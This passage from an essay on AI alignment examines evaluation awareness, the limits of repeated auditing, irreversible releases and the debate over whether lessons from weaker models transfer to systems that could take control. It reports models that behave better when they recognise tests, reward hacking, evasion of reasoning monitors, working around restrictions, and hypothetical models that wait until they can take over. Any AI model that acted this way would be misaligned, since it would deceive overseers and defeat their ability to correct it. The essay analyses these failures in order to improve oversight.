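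Hacker Opus's misbehaviour depended on a condition that ordinary tests left out, so a developer could easily misread the model's clean results in those tests as a sign that the bad training had done no lasting damage. Both Anthropic studies used models that researchers had pushed towards cheating, so the studies are better evidence of how corrections can fail than of how often they fail in commercial models.

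### Models that recognise tests

A fix may also work only when the model recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters most when it changes the model's behavior. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use evaluations to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

Models have been able to recognise many tests since at least 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues that used 1,000 records of conversations and agent work from both tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall at telling the two apart, and 0.95 on agent work. The models suspected a test more often than they should have.

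In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train this sort of misconduct out of two OpenAI models. They taught the models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information or deliberately doing badly in a test. Covert actions fell sharply, but the trained models also recognised tests more often, and further experiments indicated that this recognition itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better detection of tests, and might not carry over to real use. In later research, OpenAI acknowledged that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

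OpenAI returned to the subject in December 2026, in a publication on measuring alignment that it based partly on its own comparison of tests with real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reported that comparison and found that models respected warnings less often in tests than in real use, whereas the usual fear is that they behave better in tests. All six models showed a gap, of between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. They mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of similar cases in real use.

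The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it. To check this, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models about the test. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it.

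This can mislead a developer that trains a model to do better on the test. If training taught the models only to guess the purpose correctly every time, and the association held, their overall success rate would rise from 46.1 per cent to about 61 per cent without any change in how they treat warnings in real use. The comparison is limited because the researchers had only six models and could match test cases with real ones only roughly.

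Other evidence supports the common fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

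Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 per cent of attempts across a set of such traps, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary coding task whose grader happened to have weaknesses, it exploited them, and overall it seemed to overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a few days, and peralice called it very tentative. If the findings are right, Anthropic reduced cheating mainly in situations that look like traps.

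The same doubt applies to rankings of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests in which the company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that wide probably reflects a real difference in training, but the tests don't show how well Astra would do in work that looks nothing like a test.

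Recognising a test is harmless if the model acts the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for internal signs that a model has recognised a test and that this has shaped a specific choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about which way those choices went or how large the effect was. The audit is too optimistic if recognition makes a model more careful, but it may be too harsh if recognition confuses the model, as in OpenAI's study.

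### Many checks, used many times

Any one test can mislead, so a developer might use many different ones. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes this as the main plan for early AGI. Bowman doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to get it right by theory, but he thinks developers can still catch and correct their mistakes.

Under this plan, a developer audits a model several times during training, using methods that differ as much as possible. The developer examines the model's internals, tries to provoke bad behaviour, and monitors the model after release. On finding a warning sign, the developer looks for the approximate cause in the training records and data, goes back to a point before the fault arose, changes the training and tries again. Rewinding fits the third premise better than adding a correction on top, because it discards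 the training that caused the fault.

Bowman expects about half a dozen good checks to be enough for systems at roughly human level. To evade them all, a misaligned model would have to tell real opportunities from many artificial ones without revealing its intentions in its written reasoning or in the parts of its internals that people can read. He also observes that researchers have found essentially no accidentally misaligned models that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is encouraging, but a model that fooled every test would not have been discovered.

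Using several checks helps more when the checks differ from one another. Suppose each of six checks misses 30 per cent of misaligned models. If their misses are unrelated, all six together miss 0.3<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.07 per cent. But if 5 per cent of misaligned models recognise every kind of test and behave well in all of them, the six checks together miss slightly more than 5 per cent, about 70 times as many. Reading a model's internals may help, since it does not rely only on the model's behaviour.

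Bowman acknowledges that the plan's other weakness is repetition. Each time a developer finds a warning sign, adjusts the training and tries again, it selects a little for models that can get past the checks. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat this thousands of times without much damage, but with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many. More generally, if a developer trains a model against a monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

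For example, suppose each round of training has a 50 per cent chance of producing a well-aligned model and a 1 per cent chance of producing a misaligned one that passes every check. Otherwise, the model fails a check and the developer starts another round. The model that finally passes has a 1 in 51 chance of being misaligned, or about 2 per cent. If training produces a well-aligned model only 5 per cent of the time and the 1 per cent chance stays the same, that rises to 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent.

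The developer does not know which of these situations it is in, but the number of rounds is a clue. The better process needs two rounds on average and the worse one about 17. A pass after many failures is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than a pass on the first or second attempt, even if the checks work as well as before. If the adjustments target the warning signs, the checks may also get worse. If the chance that a misaligned model goes undetected rises from 1 to 5 per cent with the worse process, the model that finally passes is as likely to be misaligned as not.

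Bowman says a developer that keeps failing in the same way should change its plans and explain publicly, as well as it can, why alignment seems so hard. He also proposes that researchers who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the checks need work, but if they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because there are far more ways to be misaligned than any team can try. He expects the plan to become unreliable once systems reason much better than people, especially about AI safety.

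Anthropic has since acknowledged part of the problem. In its 2026 risk report, it said that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company is making its tests more realistic and intends to keep separate lines of argument for safety so that it doesn't depend on those tests alone.

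### How to recognise a real fix

In the opening example, the monitor's count of false claims of success fell from 400 a month to 200, and the developer could not tell whether the agent had improved or had become more convincing. It could find out by checking a random sample of tasks, whether or not the monitor had flagged them. Suppose the agent does 50,000 tasks a month, so that the original 1,000 false claims were 2 per cent of the total. Reviewers sample 2,000 tasks and run the finished code themselves, because if they only read the agent's summaries they could miss the same false claims as the monitor. They should find about 40 false claims if nothing has changed and about 20 if the rate has halved, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. This is expensive, but it measures how often the agent makes false claims rather than how often the monitor catches them.

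A developer can also keep some tests out of the correction process. If engineers use four tests to guide retraining and a fifth only at the end, an improvement on all five is much better evidence that the cause was fixed than an improvement on the four. The fifth has to differ in more than wording, since Anthropic's cheating model would have passed any number of extra tests in chat form. Behaviour in real use is the best test of this kind, so it mattered that OpenAI reported safer conduct in use after it improved its long-running model on tests built from incidents.

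Experiments can test a suspected cause. OpenAI could train one version of GPT-4o with every change in the April update except the thumbs ratings, and another with the ratings alone. If sycophancy disappeared from the first and appeared in the second, the ratings would be the main cause. If it appeared in neither, the cause would be the combination of changes, and removing the ratings would be one of several possible fixes. To test the role of evaluation awareness, researchers can change only what the model believes about its situation, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A corrected model should behave about equally well whatever it believes.

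Outsiders can rarely do any of this because they lack the training data, earlier versions of the model and records of real use. A small exception began in November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a plan for some Transluce staff to work inside OpenAI for six weeks and judge how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

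All of these methods are weaker against a model that deliberately behaves well until it can take control. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, argues that if models often know about an audit and can hide their aims from it, a clean result should not reassure anyone. It suggests measuring how good models are at evading audits, and trusting audits less the better models are at it. By that standard, audits may be becoming less trustworthy. In OpenAI's tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some cases was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

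## Irreversible harm and the value of being able to undo a release

If a misaligned model passes every audit, its developer may still learn from its behavior after release, provided the damage can still be corrected. The argument's fourth premise is that failures are survivable and correctable. This premise can be false because the harm is irreparable, because the developer cannot withdraw the system, or because the failure damages whatever people would have used to correct it.

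### Harm beyond repair

Deaths are irreversible, but they do not stop the survivors from learning. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes that killed everyone on board. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) distinguishes endurable disasters, from which the people affected can recover, from terminal ones, which kill them or permanently ruin their prospects. Such a crash is terminal for its passengers but endurable for humanity. An existential risk is the risk of a disaster that is terminal for humanity as a whole.

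Bostrom wrote that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error", because nobody would have a chance to learn from the error. People have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before seeing any proof. His earliest man-made example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but an experiment was not a safe way to find out.

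Many possible failures lie between a plane crash and extinction. A developer can stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice by withdrawing the model. But if somebody uses a model to make a contagious pathogen, the pathogen will keep spreading after the developer has found and corrected the fault, and the correction can only prevent later cases.

Knowledge can be equally hard to contain. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The research was soon openly published, and nobody can withdraw a method that others have read.

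### Releases that nobody can recall

A developer can replace a model that it hosts, but if the weights are public, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Most users probably will, because they want the better model, but someone who downloaded the old one to write malware has a reason to keep it. The feedback loop can therefore still reduce accidents with open models, but it does much less to prevent misuse.

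Suppose criminals exploit a weakness in a model 50 times a day. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the weakness in 30 days, the criminals exploit it about 1,500 times. If they have their own copies of the model and continue at the same rate for three years, the total is almost 55,000. They would stop only when they found a better tool or their targets improved their defences.

Users can also change a model once they have its weights. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 statement that anyone thinking of sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person could feasibly modify them, including by further training. While a hosted model has to be safe in the form its developer offers, an open model has to remain safe after any modification that users can cheaply make, perhaps with methods that nobody has invented yet. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests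 is a weak safeguard if a user can train it to comply again.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers outside the large companies can examine an open model and repeat each other's experiments on it, as they can with the small model that Chen and colleagues' agents repaired. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to worry that the developer will alter or retire it. Releasing another weak model also adds little danger if equally capable ones are already public.

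Being unable to undo a release matters most for a model that is more capable than anything already public, because its developer knows least about what people will do with it. The developer could host such a model first and publish the weights only after seeing how people try to misuse it, but would still not learn what people could do by retraining it.

Theft can put a hosted model in the same position without the developer choosing it, since thieves are unlikely to install safety updates. So a hosted release stays reversible only while the developer's security holds.

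### How Viking 1 lost contact with Earth

In 1982, a software fix sent to NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been on Mars since July 1976, made further fixes impossible. The lander's batteries were wearing out. Engineers restored some of their capacity by discharging them deeply, but in one case 80 per cent of the gain disappeared within four months. After a review in August, the engineers adopted a new routine that charged the batteries less often and for shorter periods. On 11 November they sent the lander new battery software, which accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

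*Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) explains why the lander was so vulnerable. It had two radio receivers, and one had already failed. The other was permanently connected to the movable antenna, so both the commands from Earth and the lander's replies depended on the program that kept the antenna pointing at Earth. Engineers tried for four months to regain contact. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that they had probably lost the lander for good, though they would listen once more on 5 May, when it was due to transmit without a command.

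Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, uses the Viking case in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He argues that the ability to send updates was a clever way to cope with the lander's distance, but never made it like a car that a mechanic can walk up to and repair, because any fault in the update mechanism brought back the original problem of distance. He mistakenly writes that the antenna pointed at an orbiter. It pointed at Earth, and ground controllers had switched off Viking's last orbiter in 1980, but the mistake does not affect his argument.

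The engineers had good reason to send the update. The batteries were already failing, and commands sent by radio had helped keep the lander working for more than six years. But after the first receiver failed, every update put the only remaining channel at risk. A lander that automatically restored its previous software after a month without hearing from Earth might have survived the same mistake.

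OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the old version and could restore it without relying on the new one to work properly. A company would have more trouble undoing a release if it let AI agents run the systems that monitor and replace them. When an agent inside OpenAI switched off a user's security notifications, a person could switch them back on. An agent that could also change passwords might lock out the people who needed to correct it, even unintentionally. In the extreme case, an AI system could take control and prevent people from correcting it at all.

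### The value of waiting

Economists have long studied irreversible decisions, mostly in relation to the natural environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. An owner who waits can learn more about that value and still build if the land turns out not to be worth preserving. Building first removes this choice because the land cannot be restored. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

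An AI developer faces a similar choice. Suppose a new system has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 5 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, the total loss is 20 when the developer can withdraw it after one period, and 100 when the developer cannot. The expected value of releasing it now is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 if the developer can withdraw it, and

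0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 if the developer cannot.

The developer could instead wait for one period. If pre-release tests during that period show whether the system is safe, the developer will release it only if it is safe, and will have one period left to benefit from it. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it can release the system late, with the same risk and half the benefit, or never release it.

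| Choice | Developer can withdraw the system | Developer cannot withdraw the system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release now | 7 | −1 |
| Wait, and tests settle the question | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 2.5 | 0 |

If the developer can withdraw the system, it should release it now, because even perfect tests would not be worth a period's delay. If it cannot, it should wait for the tests. Without any prospect of learning, it should never release such a system, because a late release would be worth −5.5. The information is therefore worth 4.5 while the developer can still choose whether to release, and nothing after an irreversible release.

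Quasi-option value can matter even when an immediate release looks worthwhile. At a 7 per cent chance of harm, an immediate, irreversible release is worth 2.3, but waiting for the tests is worth 4.65. A developer that only checked whether the benefits exceeded the risks would release too early. Below about 4.8 per cent, the delay loses more value than the tests add.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that an irreversible action may still be the right one, quoting Arrow and Fisher's own caution to that effect. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and the decision-maker weighs those reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

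### When only a release can answer the question

The arguments so far favour waiting only if the developer can learn something by waiting. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is instead that people learn some things only by using a system. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development is stronger when development is the only way to get the information. They gave the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much is there. But they thought environmental harms were usually different, because scientists can study rare plants without building on their habitat.

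They also asked how much development it takes to get the information. In the example above, suppose the developer releases the irreversible system to a tenth of its users, and that both the benefit and the harm shrink in proportion. If this small release always reveals whether the system is harmful, its value is

0.9 × (0.5 + 5) − 0.1 × 10 = 3.95.

This is far better than releasing the system to everyone or to no one. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users raises the value to about 4.4, nearly as much as perfect tests would give.

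But a small release may fail to reveal the harm. If the developer goes ahead whenever no harm appears in the first period, the small release is worse than no release unless it has at least a 56 per cent chance of exposing a harmful system. The harm also may not shrink with the number of users. One trusted user who accidentally released a pathogen could cause the full loss of 100, and the value of the small release would then be about −5 even if everyone learned immediately whether the system was harmful.

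Limited internal use at OpenAI exposed the long-running model's attempts to get past restrictions, but the sycophancy of GPT-4o became clear only after a public release. Cautious internal use may therefore reveal much about a model's conduct before the developer has to risk an irreversible release, but it reveals less about how millions of outside users will behave.

### A model of gradual adoption

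*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, only some sectors will be able to switch back.

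In a simple version of the model, where the technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch before any disaster if

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is what it gains immediately by switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. Their product is the yearly risk of being trapped. The bracket is the value of what a trapped sector loses, including the output it would have had from the old technology and any damage that exceeds the new technology's output. Here δ is the damage relative to the new technology's output, g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are the two growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people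 discount the future.

As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come, and more sectors should switch to the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent initial probability of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. The probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. They also assume that a disaster would cause damage of between one and five times a sector's output, and that the chance of being trapped is a half. Under these assumptions, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

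If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth delays full adoption in the model because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This extra caution applies to the later stages of adoption. By the same formula, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one, because the faster one soon becomes clearly more productive.

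The result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) reports that if damage stays fixed, adoption should be much quicker, and quicker still for a faster-growing technology. They think growing damage fits AI better, which is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks. The 40- and 60-year figures also depend on the two technologies starting out equally productive, so that early delay sacrifices little output. If the new technology were already twice as productive, about a quarter of sectors would switch immediately under the formula with 2.6 per cent growth. The model therefore supports gradual adoption more strongly than it supports any particular timetable.

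Acemoglu and Lensman also assumed that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumed that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Learning then becomes a reason to adopt faster if people can reverse adoption. If they cannot, an optimist, who expects the benefits to exceed the harm, should be more cautious than if there were nothing to learn. A pessimist may have reason to adopt a little to learn about the harm.

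Gans had in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considered similar to the harms people feared from earlier technologies. His argument is strongest for such harms, since people can see them and respond. It does not justify an experiment that might kill everyone. Both models also assume that a period without observed harm is evidence of safety, but this evidence is much weaker if a system hides its failures.

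### The cost of holding back

Withholding a system also causes losses, some of them permanent. If an AI system would have helped find a cure a year earlier, the patients who die in that year will not benefit from a later release. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability law. Some of the missing devices might have helped people, though nobody can identify the patients who went without them.

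To include this in the worked example, suppose the benefit of a safe system in the first period is 20 instead of 5, because many patients need it immediately. An irreversible release is then worth 0.9 × 25 − 10, or 12.5, while waiting for the tests is still worth only 4.5. The developer should release the system without waiting if the first period's benefit is more than about 11. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle the decision either way, because deaths caused by waiting are as irreversible as deaths caused by a faulty system.

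The losses from delay and from disaster can still differ in size and in what remains possible afterward. In Bostrom's terms, a year's delay may be terminal for some patients but is endurable for humanity, which can release the system the following year. An existential disaster would also take away every later benefit, including the cures. Lost benefits are therefore a strong argument against delay when a system could harm thousands of people but save more. They are a much weaker argument when a system might end humanity's ability to correct its mistakes, unless the delay would be very long or would itself add to the danger.

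### Keeping a release reversible

OpenAI expects that the risks of some future models may become unacceptable even given their benefits. In such cases, its 2025 statement suggests testing models in secure, controlled settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing technologies developed by an AI system "rather than the AI itself". The statement uses "may" for the last two and does not define when a risk becomes unacceptable, so it is a list of options rather than a commitment.

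Restricting access makes a release easier to reverse but reduces what the developer learns. By the rule of three, a failure-free trial with a small group cannot rule out hundreds of failures a day among the public. Trusted users also tend not to try what untrustworthy ones would. And a closed setting may not stay closed, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Releasing only a system's products can work well when people can check those products separately. A company could keep a drug-designing model on its own machines and put one of the model's drugs through ordinary trials. If the drug later proved harmful, the company could withdraw it, as the makers of RotaShield withdrew their vaccine. This approach doesn't help when the product is the model's conversation. A product can also carry a danger that nobody thought to check for, as in Wentworth's example of a fusion generator that people could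 turn into a bomb. A company cannot take back such a design after publishing it.

Governments can control where a technology spreads first. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. A social media company may profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy, so it may be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A uniform tax can slow adoption in every sector but cannot change the order. A government could instead let low-risk sectors adopt freely and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the evidence improves. To do this, it has to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous.

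Withdrawing a system is also practical only if people have something else to use. In a commentary for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommended reforms to institutions and infrastructure that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. He warned that by the time a harm appears, developers may have invested so much in one type of AI system that they cannot easily switch to another. Something similar happened with nuclear power, where military needs shaped reactor designs more than safety or efficiency did. He suggested that governments fund several AI designs, even if one dominates the market. A hospital or bank can preserve an alternative on a small scale by keeping its previous system working and retaining enough staff who know how to use it.

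## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for systems that could take control

A hospital can return to its old system only while somebody can switch off the new one. An AI system that could take control might prevent people from switching it off, so they would have to learn how to keep it safe mostly by studying weaker systems. The fifth premise, that lessons transfer to the successor, is therefore hardest to defend at the first critical try. This is the first time an alignment failure would end human control, so nobody could learn from the failure.

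### The argument from before and after

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares built much of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around this problem. They divide the development of AI into a time before any system could kill everyone or resist correction, and a time after. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers can safely test and correct their alignment methods only in the time before.
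2. The methods have to work in the time after, when a serious failure would leave nobody to correct it.
3. A system that reasons well will know whether it could take over. Good behaviour when betrayal would fail is therefore weak evidence about behaviour when betrayal would succeed.
4. No safe test can reproduce the later conditions. If the system really could take over, the test is dangerous, and if it could not, the test leaves out the condition that matters most.
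5. So the methods have to work the first time in conditions where nobody has tried them. Engineers sometimes manage this, but only when they understand their system far better than anyone understands AI.

To illustrate the third step, they imagine that a country is thinking of making your co-worker Bob its dictator. You might first make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could throw him out. As the country's dictator, he could order an army to intimidate parliament, which is very different from any option he had in the town.

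Suppose 10 per cent of candidates would abuse a real dictatorship, and a fifth of those would also abuse the mock one. If Bob behaves well in the town, the chance that he would abuse real power falls only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Researchers could try to convince a weak system that it had a real chance to take over, and see what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might help someone with a good theory of how the system thinks. But nobody could fully test the theory until a system could really take over, and its mind might have changed a great deal by then.

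In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses NASA's Mars Observer probe to argue that people can learn a lot beforehand and still not learn enough. NASA launched the probe in 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, a valve leaked, and fuel and oxidiser vapours built up in the feed lines during the long weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky points out that the engineers had experience from earlier probes, tests on the ground and an essentially exact knowledge of the physics. But their tests had not reproduced 11 months in space, and the probe probably failed because of that difference, unlike Viking 1, which was disabled by a faulty update.

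### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He agrees that AI will not be safe by default and could cause catastrophes. He mainly objects that they see only two states, before and after, whereas he expects a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more.

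In his version of the story, Bob starts as an intern and is promoted until he manages teams of other Bobs. He then becomes the real mayor of a town, then governs a province and later a country, before anyone makes him dictator of the world. At every stage he has real power and opportunities to abuse it.

Barak also distinguishes a model's abilities from its tendencies. To take over, a model would need both dangerous abilities and a tendency to resist correction and pursue its own aims in secret. He expects such tendencies to change gradually from one model to the next, so if alignment work fails and they grow, researchers should see them in the laboratory, or users should encounter them, well before any model could kill everyone. He thinks it very unlikely that a model would develop secret aims, care only about taking over the world, identify with future models, and quietly wait for one of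 them to act.

Such a plan would also require all the Bobs to hide their intentions every time, even though they still made mistakes at everything else. Several companies would be running many copies of similar models, and Barak expects some to get caught even if each copy correctly calculated whether to attempt an escape.

The value of many copies depends on how independent they are. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.5 per cent chance of giving itself away, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one will do so is over 99 per cent. But copies with the same weights tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one.

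Barak's picture makes Bob's record much more informative. Suppose Bob holds five offices of growing importance, and that 20 per cent of would-be abusers give themselves away in the first, 30 per cent of the rest in the second, and so on up to 60 per cent in the fifth. If Bob behaves well in all five, the chance that he would abuse a dictatorship falls to about 0.7 per cent. But if four-fifths of would-be abusers are patient enough to wait for the dictatorship itself, the chance never falls below about 8 per cent, however many lesser offices he holds. The disagreement is largely about which of these cases describes a misaligned AI system.

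### Models that wait

A commenter on Barak's post explained how a gradual increase in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a model's chance of taking over successfully rises from zero by one percentage point a day, and the model knows this. If it will try only once the chance reaches 23 per cent, it behaves well for 22 days and then makes an all-out attempt.

A careful company might trick the model into overestimating its chance of success by five points. The model would then act on day 18, when its real chance was 18 per cent, and the company would probably survive and could study the attempt. But if the model waited until it believed its chance was 99 per cent, the same trick would lead it to act when its real chance was 94 per cent. Nobody knows what threshold a future model would use, or whether it would decide this way.

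Barak replied that the example assumes a model that cares only about escaping and taking over. A model with other secret aims would have reasons to act on them earlier, as an embezzler might steal small sums rather than wait for a chance to empty the bank. That is plausible for many kinds of misalignment, but it does not cover a model that would wait until it could take control.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with Barak that people will probably be able to study some models that hide their intentions. But he described a case in which this would not be enough. At one level of ability, models might learn to wait undetected, but only at a much higher level would they be able to take over. Researchers could then study only the models too weak to hide well, which might differ in important ways from those that hide successfully. Models just below the level needed to hide would be the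 most useful to study, but researchers would often fail to identify them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, also expected fairly continuous but very fast progress. He did not expect an AI system to scheme against its developer, take over a data centre, and then be caught and shut down. If several such incidents came first, he wrote, developers would have several chances to learn how to control systems that powerful.

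Events in 2026 partly support Barak. The attack on Hugging Face was one early warning, and smaller failures of the mild, early kind that Barak's view predicts have also been common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world effects and considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier.

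These incidents are weaker evidence about whether patient models exist, because much the same incidents would have occurred so far whether all misaligned models were impatient or a few were patient.

### Warnings that people patch but do not understand

Other critics accepted that warnings would appear, but doubted that developers would learn enough from them. One wrote that failures are already growing and that companies respond with one-off patches that don't fix the underlying problem. Another, who co-authored the study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, expected the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero by default as models get better at recognising tests and companies train them against whatever misbehaviour they can see. He expected people to mistake this for progress.

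Barak believes that current alignment methods will not scale and that researchers need new ones. He also accepted that AI systems might become riskier over time and that people might explain the failures away, in which case, he wrote, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". His optimism about transfer therefore depends on two other premises of the loop, that fixes address the causes of failures and that developers act on what they learn. If either premise is false, a long series of warnings could still end in the same disaster as a single missed chance.

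Even a developer that used every warning well, and might improve its monitoring after each failure, would not learn whether that monitoring works against a system that can take over until such a system exists.

Barak also expects the size of harms from AI to grow roughly exponentially, so that very bad outcomes would come well before extinction. A critic answered that failures under current methods are "continuous in probability, not continuous in failure size". If the chance of a full takeover attempt were 0.1 per cent in one generation of models, 1 per cent in the next and 10 per cent in the one after, the risk would rise steadily, but there would be about a 99 per cent chance of reaching the third generation without having seen an attempt. Both may be right about different failures. Theft and sabotage can be small or large, but a model that attempts a takeover only when it expects to win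 may never attempt one on a small scale.

Even if an alignment method works equally well on stronger models, it may not be good enough for them. Suppose the method always leaves a small error in a model's aims. A weak model with that error might still be very useful, while a much more powerful one might pursue the same slightly wrong aims until they conflicted with human survival. Similarly, a walker whose heading is wrong by one degree is only 17 metres off course after a kilometre, but 17 kilometres off after a thousand. Developers may therefore need methods that leave smaller errors in stronger models.

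Barak asked what evidence from current AI systems would change his critics' minds. One critic wanted companies to bring known failures, such as a model deleting a whole codebase or lying in its written reasoning, close to zero before they built anything more capable. But even this would probably not have changed that critic's overall view. Another participant warned that the habit of driving failure rates to zero leads people to mistake falling rates for progress.

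Barak called the before-and-after view anti-empirical because its supporters can dismiss any good result as coming from a time before AI systems could take control. That complaint is fair for some versions of the view, but experiments on current models can test the claim that opportunity changes behaviour. Researchers could vary how likely a model thinks it is to get away with misbehaviour. If its behaviour stayed the same across a wide range of likelihoods, Yudkowsky and Soares's third step would look weaker, though the experiment could not cover a system that could actually take control.

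The method of building AI may also change. Barak argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) needs a completely different approach, it will probably take longer to arrive, and the present approach is therefore less dangerous. A critic pointed out that scaling up current methods and inventing new ones might both lead to superintelligence, and that a breakthrough could come at any time. After a breakthrough, lessons from today's models would transfer less well, even if progress had been smooth until then.

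### Four ways to lose control

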